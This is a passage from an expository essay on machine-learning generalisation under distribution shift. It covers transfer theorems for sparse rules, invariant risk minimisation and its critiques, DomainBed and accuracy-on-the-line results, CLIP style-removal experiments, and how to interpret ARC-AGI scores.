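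The bound has to be loose here because it must hold for every rule in H, including the reversing rule, which is wrong about every new photo. If no rule in H used the pixel, changing only the pixel's colour would leave the divergence at zero. The bound's weakness is that it uses one divergence for the whole class, even though some rules in it are much safer than others.

The theorem that Aaronson and colleagues prove gives each rule its own guarantee. Let f be the target function, and suppose it depends on at most k of the n available features. The learner considers only rules that use at most k features. Let d now stand for the VC-dimension of those rules once we have fixed which k features they use. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is enough to have

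m ≈ (d + k ln n) / ε

training cases. With high probability, every rule h that fits them all then has an error of at most ε under any new distribution that leaves the joint distribution of certain features unchanged. These are the features that f or h uses. All other features can change in any way.

The proof starts from the fact that whether h and f agree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the old and new data, h and f disagree equally often in both, and the classical theorem limits how often they disagree on old cases. The term k ln n comes from searching for the right features, since there are at most n^k ways to choose them. It only doubles when the number of features n grows from a thousand to a million.

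Agreement on the target's features alone would not guarantee that predictions carry over. In the red pixel example, the reversing rule can go from perfect to always wrong while the proportions of cats and dogs stay the same. The theorem's guarantee for the reversing rule applies only to new photos whose corner pixels are still red, while its guarantee for the plain rule allows the pixel to be any colour.

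The training and new distributions must also agree on how often features and labels occur together, not only on how often each occurs. Suppose half the photos show cats and the rest show dogs, and half of all the photos are taken indoors, both in training and later. In training, all the cats are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors, so a rule based only on the background is always right. Later, half of each animal's photos are indoors, and the same rule is wrong half the time.

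Exact agreement is rare, so a second version of the theorem allows the relevant features to overlap only partly. If r is the ratio ρ calculated for those features alone, the learner needs about 1/r times as many cases. A third version drops the assumption that some sparse rule is perfect. If h has the fewest training errors, its new error is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest old error of any rule in the class and λ is the joint error from the earlier bound. With an opt of 2%, a λ of 5% and an r of 1/2, this comes to 14% plus ε. The divergence over the whole class has gone, but λ remains, as the impossibility theorems would lead us to expect.

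In practice, a user can check only part of the condition. Unlabelled new cases show whether the features that h uses have kept their distribution, but checking the features that f uses requires knowing which they are.

### Income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues used American census data from 2024 to test whether sparse rules transfer better. They predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, training and validating on 81,451 Californians and testing on 58,797 Texans. They turned each category, such as a place of birth, into its own column, which gave 711 columns, 287 of them from the ten features normally used for this task.

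The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. With a weaker penalty, the model uses more columns. The accuracies below are balanced, so each is the average of two accuracies, one for people with incomes above $50,000 and one for people with incomes below it.

| Columns used (average) | California, training | California, validation | Texas |
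|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| 102 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 604 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 672 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 702 | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

With 702 columns instead of 102, the model performed almost ten percentage points worse in Texas but no worse on the Californians held out for validation, so Californian data alone would not have revealed the drop. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states.

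The paper reports this result as an association between sparsity and transfer, not as a test of its theorem. It measures the change in each column separately, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and the features used by the true rule are unknown.

The number of columns may not be the main cause, either. Between the last two rows of the table, the model gained only 30 columns but lost 5.6 points in Texas. The penalty also became 200 times weaker between those rows, which allows the existing weights to grow as well. The encoding may also have contributed, because columns for categories found only in California were always zero in Texas, and the researchers dropped categories found only in Texas. Fixing the columns and varying only the size of the weights would help separate these explanations.

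### Sums of features

A rule that recognises cats uses thousands of pixels, so it isn't sparse in the pixels. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove another version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features. A rule about x₁ + x₂ uses two features but only one sum, and the number of sums doesn't change if we rotate the axes. In this version, the old and new distributions have to agree on the sums that f or h uses.

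Because there are infinitely many possible sums, this version needs more training cases, and the number grows roughly in proportion to n instead of ln n. We also have to limit what a rule can do with its sums. If the learner can choose the weights freely, one fixed rule that alternates between 0 and 1 along a single sum can give any labels to any number of suitably placed points.

The change does not settle the choice between green and grue, because it covers only linear redescriptions and the grue translation isn't linear. The time t is 0 before the date T and 1 afterwards, and e is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The grue-like feature g is 0 when t and e are equal and 1 when they differ. If g were a weighted sum of t and e, plus any constant, its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the first total is 0 and the second is 2.

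If rules may do anything with their sums, the grue and green rules need the same number of sums. A learner that receives t and g needs only g for the grue rule and only t + g for the green rule, since a stone is an emerald exactly when that sum is 1. If rules may only compare a sum with a threshold, which rule a learner can express depends on its starting features. A learner that receives t and g can express the grue rule but not the green one, and the reverse is true for a learner that receives t and e.

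We also can't use a preference for sparsity to choose between two equally sparse rules that both fit the data, such as one based on the animal and one based on the grass. To choose between them, we need cases in which the animal or the grass appears without the other, or at least data from sources in which the two are correlated to different degrees.

### A cause, an outcome and an effect

Practitioners usually shuffle data from different sources together before training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this discards useful evidence. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photos and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

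Their main example has three quantities, which we can think of as rainfall upstream (X₁), the level of a river (Y) and the reading on a gauge (X₂), each measured as a difference from its average. Rainfall has variance σ². The river level is rainfall plus noise that also has variance σ², and the gauge reading is the river level plus noise with variance 1. The two training environments have σ² equal to 10 and 20. Fitting a linear rule for predicting Y in each environment gives the following coefficients.

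| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| rainfall only | 1 | 1 |
| gauge only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| both: rainfall, gauge | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 |

The gauge's coefficient in the second row is its covariance with Y (2σ²) divided by its own variance (2σ² + 1), so it varies with σ². Of the three rules, only the one based on rainfall alone has the same coefficient in both environments.

If we pool equal amounts of data from both environments, the best rule is 0.0625 X₁ + 0.9375 X₂. Its mean squared error is below 1 in each environment, whereas the rainfall rule's errors are 10 and 20. But if the gauge sticks at 1,000, the pooled rule will predict a level of about 940 regardless of the river's actual level. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a rule by its worst error over all possible changes to the equations for X₁ and X₂, together with limited changes in the noise of Y. Only the rainfall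 rule has a finite error by that standard.

Several existing methods fail to find the rainfall rule. Minimising the worst error among the training environments amounts to weighting the environments differently, and any such weighting still favours the gauge. Methods that select features with the same distribution in every environment would reject rainfall, because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier method, selects rules whose errors have the same distribution in every environment, and it would reject the rainfall rule because the noise in Y changes.

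### Invariant risk minimisation

The alternative proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the input such that the same final predictor is the best one to put on top of Φ in every environment. Among the representations that satisfy this, it chooses the one with the lowest total error. The search is very hard, so their practical version treats Φ as the whole predictor and minimises

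Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + κ (slope of Rₑ(wΦ) at w = 1)²].

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss.

We can check that this works for the river. Take any rule aX₁ + bX₂ and let s = a + b. With squared error, the slope is zero when

σ²(s² + b² − s − b) + b² = 0.

In a single environment, many rules that use the gauge satisfy this equation. A rule satisfies it for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the expression in brackets is zero, and then b must be zero too. That leaves a = 0 or a = 1. The rule with a = 0, which always predicts the average level, is also invariant, but it has a larger error, so a strong enough penalty leads to the rainfall rule.

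*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises a general result for linear predictors. Under certain conditions on how the data are generated, a predictor that IRM finds in sufficiently diverse training environments remains invariant in all other environments.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs sufficiently diverse training environments, and this requirement is demanding. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies cases where some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have one that varies between environments, assuming unlimited data from each environment. If everything is linear, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more environments than varying features. When there are as many environments as varying features, or fewer, IRM relies on varying features, and there is even a rule that uses only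 those features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant rule.

Features whose strength varies can look stable when combined. Suppose grass and bright light are both evidence for "cow", with strengths of 1 and 3 in one country and 3 and 1 in another, and equal noise. Their total strength is 4 in both countries, so a rule that adds the two features passes the test for invariance. The rule would fail if the test included a third country with a different total. Photos may have thousands of such features, but few datasets come from thousands of identifiable sources.

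The results are worse without the assumption of linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost identical to the best invariant rule on the training environments and almost optimal for the penalised version of IRM. In environments that differ enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ordinary rule fitted to pooled data, and if the misleading correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The predictor is much like grue, with a change of environment in place of a change of date. The theorem shows that the objective doesn't exclude such predictors, but it doesn't show that training will usually find one.

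*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM, and can then do worse on new environments than ordinary training. These failures occur even when the method uses the exact distributions rather than a sample. With a sample, the method is also extremely sensitive to chance variation.

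### Making the errors equal

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses a simpler signal, the differences in average loss between environments. It assumes that later shifts will go in the same directions as the differences between training environments but may go further. With m environments, the method minimises

(1 − mc) × (largest loss) + c × (sum of the losses),

where a more negative c means further extrapolation. Suppose rule A has losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in two environments, and rule B has 0.22 in both. Rule A has the lower average and the lower maximum. With c = −1, however, rule A scores 3 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.30, as if a third environment continued the trend from 0.10 to 0.20, while rule B scores 0.22. The method therefore prefers rule B. A simpler variant adds a penalty on the variance of the losses.

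Unlike IRM, penalising unequal losses can help with a pure covariate shift, because it can lead a model to do better on kinds of cases that are rare in training. If the correct rule is the same in every environment, the complete input already passes IRM's test for invariance, so the test gives no basis for preferring one part of the input to another.

Equal losses are a poor guide when some environments are noisier than others, as the paper acknowledges. In the river example, the rainfall rule has losses of 10 and 20 and the pooled rule has losses of about 0.92 and 0.96, so a preference for equal losses would favour the pooled rule, which relies on the gauge. IRM does better there because it compares the best predictors across environments, not the size of their errors.

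### Knowing what differs between two places

Some methods try to discover from data which relationships are stable, but sometimes we know enough about the causes to work this out. In Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability*, we start with a diagram of what causes what, mark where two populations may differ, and derive which results can carry over and which quantities we must measure again.

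Suppose a trial in one city finds that 80% of treated patients under 60 recover, compared with 40% of older ones. If 75% of the city's patients are under 60, the overall rate is 70%. In a second city, only 25% are under 60. If the cities differ only in their patients' ages, importance weighting gives an expected rate of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% in the second city.

Now suppose that 80% and 40% are the recovery rates of patients with and without an online account at the hospital, and that accounts predict recovery only because younger people are more likely to have one. The second city introduced accounts later, so only 25% of its patients have one instead of 75%, but its patients have the same mix of ages as those in the first city. Weighting by accounts again gives 50%, but the right answer is 70%, the same rate as in the first city. The numbers are the same in both examples, so they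 can't be used to determine whether to adjust.

Causal methods have to assume that something stays fixed. The usual assumption, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes it, is that the mechanism producing the outcome is the same everywhere while the other variables may change. That is reasonable for how rain affects rivers but wrong for what people call soft drinks, which depends on the region. A feature can also be a reliable predictor across distributions without causing the outcome. If flu produces fever at the same rate everywhere and is equally common everywhere, the chance that a feverish patient has flu can stay the same, although fever doesn't cause flu. But someone who wants to prevent flu does need to know which causes the other.

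### Using features that change

Discarding every unstable feature can make predictions much less accurate. The rainfall rule's error is more than ten times that of the rule that uses the gauge, and if the gauge never sticks, the town gains nothing by ignoring it. Arjovsky and colleagues' standard covers every possible failure of the gauge, however unlikely.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, argue for keeping unstable features when they add information. If a photo is too blurred to show whether an animal is a cow or a camel, a person will look at the background. Let c be the stable features, such as the animal's shape, and b the unstable ones, such as the grass. b is useful if the probability of the label given both c and b differs from its probability given c alone.

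That condition alone is weak, because it compares the best possible predictors within one distribution. We still have to find out how b relates to the label in a new place. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and that shape and background are independent among animals of the same kind. An animal's shape alone gives a 60% probability that it is a cow, or odds of 1.5. If 90% of the animals seen on grass are cows, grass gives odds of 9, and the combined odds are 13.5, or a probability of about 93%. If only 30% of the animals seen on grass in the new country are cows, the combined probability is about 39%.

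Stable Feature Boosting, a method that Cian Eastwood and colleagues published in 2023, estimates the new meaning of grass without new labels. It uses the shape to guess a label for each new photo, then corrects for the guesses' known error rates. Let h₁ be the fraction of cows that the shape rule recognises and h₀ the fraction of camels. Then

P(cow | grass) = (fraction of grass photos guessed "cow" + h₀ − 1) / (h₀ + h₁ − 1).

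If both rates are 80% and the shape rule guesses "cow" for 38% of the new country's grass photos, the estimate is 0.18/0.6, or 30%. The shape rule doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must do better than chance and have the same error rates in the new country.

Li and colleagues object that the method also assumes cows are equally common everywhere. If they are not, the probability of "cow" given the shape changes too. But the ratio of the odds of "cow" given the shape to the overall odds of "cow" stays constant as long as each kind of animal keeps the same distribution of shapes. Li and colleagues' method learns this ratio separately and uses the background to estimate which training environment a new photo most resembles.

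This is a good argument against discarding a feature just because it is unstable. But someone still has to separate the stable features from the unstable ones, which is the difficulty that limits IRM. For this step, Li and colleagues rely on a theorem that requires at least one more environment than there are unstable dimensions, a threshold much like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Li and colleagues concede that such conditions are hard to verify in practice.

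## What tests on shifted data have found

When nobody can verify in advance that a rule will carry over, we can train models in some environments and measure their accuracy in another. This test can detect a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if that feature becomes misleading in the new data, so the results are easy to misread.

### DomainBed

In *domain generalization*, a learner gets labelled data from several environments, called domains, and has to make predictions in another without seeing any data from it. By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for doing this, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under equal conditions, using a common set of tests called DomainBed.

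DomainBed has seven image datasets. In one, the environments are art, cartoons, photos and sketches of the same kinds of object, and in another, wildlife cameras in different places. The researchers hid each environment in turn and trained on the rest. Besides ERM, they tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), methods that give more weight to environments with larger errors, and methods that make a network's internal features statistically similar in every environment. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

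ERM did about as well as the specialised methods. When the researchers chose settings using only the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best other method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that some competing methods might also improve with the same large networks and careful tuning.

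Some of the information ERM used about which features matter came from people. For all but the two datasets of handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the images. They cropped and flipped photos, changed their colours and turned some grey, without changing the labels. They describe this as removing features, since it teaches a network to ignore whatever the alterations change.

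### Choosing settings without test data

Each method has settings to choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. In domain generalization, no cases from the new environment are available for comparing these settings, so choosing them requires an assumption about how that environment will resemble the old ones.

Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's datasets, shows how accuracy on held-out cases can favour the wrong rule. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from handwritten digits that a model has to sort into low and high. They reversed a quarter of the labels, so a perfect rule about shape is right 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that the colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in a third. Suppose we hide the third environment and keep whichever rule does best on held-out cases from the other two. We keep the colour rule, because it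 is right 85% of the time on average and the shape rule 75%. In the hidden environment, the colour rule is right only 10% of the time.

It wouldn't help here to instead leave out one training environment at a time and keep the settings that do best on the omitted one, because a colour rule learned in either of the first two environments works well in the other.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing the settings using cases from the hidden environment. They don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what the other ways of choosing settings missed.

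| Cases used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held-out cases from every training environment | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| one training environment left out at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| cases from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over the three choices of hidden environment. If we hide either of the first two, the training data include the reversed colours, which remove most of colour's predictive value, and a model can learn the shape. Scores of 75% in those two cases and 10% in the third average about 53%, close to the first row. In the last row, IRM comes much closer to the 75% that a shape rule would achieve in every environment. So the search had produced good versions of IRM, but the training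 environments provided no basis for choosing them.

Adding training environments helps only if the colour rule mostly fails in them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that a large gap remained between the worst and median accuracy after adding an environment in which colour indicated the same labels as before, but less reliably. Adding one in which the colours were mostly reversed made the gap much smaller.

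ERM still often gets the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks, but it compares less well in newer tests where a spurious feature changes sharply. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, where backgrounds are misleading, and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Its method uses a small amount of unlabelled data from the new environment, which DomainBed's rules forbid. Several other methods that used such data did worse than ERM. The paper explains that making two environments look statistically alike can align their backgrounds or colours instead of the features that matter.

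The amount of training data also affects the comparison. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested models on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69% on new data, IRM 72% and a model that received only grey images 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90%, 91% and 93%. DomainBed's result is therefore good evidence that none of the specialised methods was a general improvement on ERM, but it doesn't show that ERM finds the relevant features.

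### Accuracy on the line

If we can predict a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data, we may not need to know which features it uses. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, including neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the training distribution and on cases from a different one. They then used Φ⁻¹ to convert both accuracies to the bell-curve scale Mukherjee and colleagues used for rates of unsafe answers.

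On many datasets, the results fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models on a second collection of small photos, made in much the same way as the original, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Longer training, more data and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. Models were less accurate on the new data, but those that did better on the old data also did better on the new data. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, for example, 90% accuracy on the old data corresponds to about 82% on the new data, and 99% corresponds to about 95%.

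Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this could happen. Two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier measures position along some direction θ of length 1, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, the centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

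The first term is the same straight line for every classifier, while the second varies between classifiers. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, and θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so the points stay close to the line.

This explanation holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ, the relationship can be far from linear. A shift that reverses a spurious feature would similarly disrupt the linear relationship, because the second term would then depend on how much each model used that feature.

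The paper also reports exceptions. In a test with tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of variation underspecification. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to photos, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. That rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photos, as we would expect from their model of the two clouds. For wildlife photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife data.

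### Why the line may hide a problem

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with a strong positive relation between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new is usually the wrong place to look for reliance on spurious features, because its spurious features haven't changed in a harmful way. The relation seems reassuring only because a model that relied on such features should do better on the old data and worse on the new, which assumes a harmful change.

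The coloured digits example shows why. Suppose the shape rule is right 75% of the time on every dataset, the colour rule is right 90% of the time on the training data, and models differ only in how many cases they decide by colour.

| Cases decided by colour | Old data | New data, colour right 80% of the time | New data, colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
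| all | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If colour's reliability falls only to 80%, the order of the models stays the same, with the one that completely ignores shape in first place. The order reverses only if colour's reliability falls below that of shape, which is 75%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general condition of this kind, that the non-causal correlation must reverse or become weak enough in the new data.

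In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. A model fitted by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training cases but 14% on the test cases. A predictor that used only shape scored about 85% on both.

Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined still show accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had already pointed out that DomainBed, apart from Colored MNIST, was not designed to test spurious correlations, and that another benchmark tests models on satellite images from later years than the training images but does not reverse any correlation found in training. ERM's good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about which features it uses.

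These benchmarks contain changes that really occur, and harmful reversals may be rare. If they are, that is a good reason to keep using ERM for satellite images, but an average can hide reversals that affect only some cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches the new data for groups of cases on which the relation breaks down, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search through thousands of cases may find such a group by chance. These groups are more convincing because their members have a recognisable meaning in common, but predicting a group in advance and then testing it on fresh cases would give stronger evidence.

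A missing line doesn't prove that models rely on spurious features, either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data negative. To test for reliance on a particular feature, we have to know that it changed enough. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations.

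### CLIP without the sketches

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen describes a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. CLIP is a good test of this assumption because its training data come from the web and might include almost any kind of image. CLIP recognises sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet do, but its training data contain many sketches and paintings.

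In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues first compared test images with their nearest neighbours in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart there and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate. This suggests that similarity matters, but sketches with close counterparts may also be easier to classify for other reasons.

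The researchers therefore trained new models after deleting every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend among ImageNet-trained models, a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would get about 14% of the sketches right. The researchers concluded that close similarity to the test images could not explain most of CLIP's success.

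A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed a whole visual style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, as renditions (mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or as ambiguous. They then used a classifier based on these labels to assemble 57 million images, almost all natural. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

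| Training images, about 57 million in each set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When renditions were removed from the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The filter also discarded many ambiguous images, which might have been useful, but their absence can't explain the drop. The dataset in the second row lacks those images too, and the model trained on it did slightly better on renditions than the one trained on random web images.

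The two experiments removed different images from the training data. The 2023 experiment might remove a sketch of a dog but leave sketches of cats and chairs. After it removed close matches to all six of its test sets, 187 million images remained, and at least 6.4% of them were renditions. CLIP could have learned from these how sketches differ from photos, and learned from photos what dogs look like. The 2023 paper left open whether combining the two explained the result.

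CLIP can do well on a picture without having trained on a near-duplicate, but it does much better if it has trained on pictures in the same style. Goodman's objection to similarity applies here, because a test sketch can be unlike every training image overall and still resemble millions of them in style, the one respect that is difficult for a model trained on photos.

The 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper, which is fair for the conclusion that CLIP generalises well to unfamiliar kinds of image. But some transfer remained, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing when there are hundreds of categories, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The relative loss from removing renditions was about the same for datasets of 4 million and 57 million images. This suggests that much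 larger datasets would show a similar loss, but nobody has confirmed this by repeating the experiment at the scale of today's largest models.

A model that has seen many styles can still be misled by other spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models on questions about images where spurious correlations lead to errors, and the best model scored 37.9%. That result is for the models of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

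### New puzzles and new games

It is hard to know what a web-scale training set contains, so some researchers write new tasks. The best-known are the ARC-AGI tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Countless rules fit the examples, so the solver has to decide which of the grids' features matter. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without prior training.

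ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. An agent has to explore an unfamiliar, turn-based environment and work out the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). People can solve all the environments. In ARC Prize's published results, the best scores rose quickly between May 2025 and July 2026.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
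| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. A model might therefore fail a game with one harness because it loses track of its earlier discoveries, yet solve the game with the other harness, even though its training is the same.

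These results may mean that models have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden, which it says prevents memorisation (ARC Prize, 2026). Solving some new puzzles doesn't require a large training set. ARC Prize describes a system called CompressARC that learns from one puzzle at a time, without pretraining or outside data, and solves about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. That is slightly more than o3 managed in 2025 but far below the scores of 2026.

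The other possible explanation is that developers have trained their models on many more tasks of the same kind. Once a format is public, anyone can write or generate thousands of similar puzzles and games. A hidden test set rules out that a model succeeded by training on copies of the test cases, but not that it succeeded by training on many different examples in the same style, as the 2024 CLIP experiment found. The public games are also a poor guide to the hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the hidden test.

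In the same month, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 92.5%. Progress on the older format was therefore well ahead of progress on the newer one, as we would expect if practice with a format matters. But the games also require exploration and memory, so they may simply be harder. The rapid improvement since March doesn't settle whether practice matters, because either better general reasoning or practice with similar games could have produced it.

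The two readings can both be partly right. A model that solves a new grid puzzle after practising on thousands of others has learned something general about grid puzzles. The same ability may not carry over to a medical record or a legal contract, where different features matter.

### What a test would have to report

The clearest evidence would come from repeating the 2024 CLIP experiment with puzzles. Suppose a model scores 90% on hidden grid puzzles, and its developer trains a second version with all grid puzzles replaced by the same amount of other material. Practice with the format explains little of the original score if the second version gets 85%, but most of it if the second version gets 20%. Training a leading model twice would be very expensive, but a developer could compare smaller models and report how the gap between the two versions' scores changes with model size.

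Outside testers can't remove anything from a company's training data, but they can ask what the developer trained the model on and when that training ended. They can then test the model on a task format that became public later. The model's first score on that format would be more informative than scores from later models, whose developers have had time to train for it. Including several new formats, with some easy tasks in each, would help testers judge whether a low score only reflected hard tasks.

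Testers should also change the tasks one feature at a time. If a puzzle's rule doesn't depend on colour, swapping red and blue throughout should only swap those colours in the solution. If the rule does depend on colour, recolouring a single object may change the solution, and a model that understands the rule will adjust its answer accordingly. Testers should report accuracy separately for each kind of change, because a high average could hide a consistent failure on one of them. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) similarly argue for splitting the total error into parts with different causes. For ARC-AGI-3, splitting the error would include running every model with the same harnesses, so that readers could separate games in which a model never found the rule from games in which it found the rule and then lost track of it.
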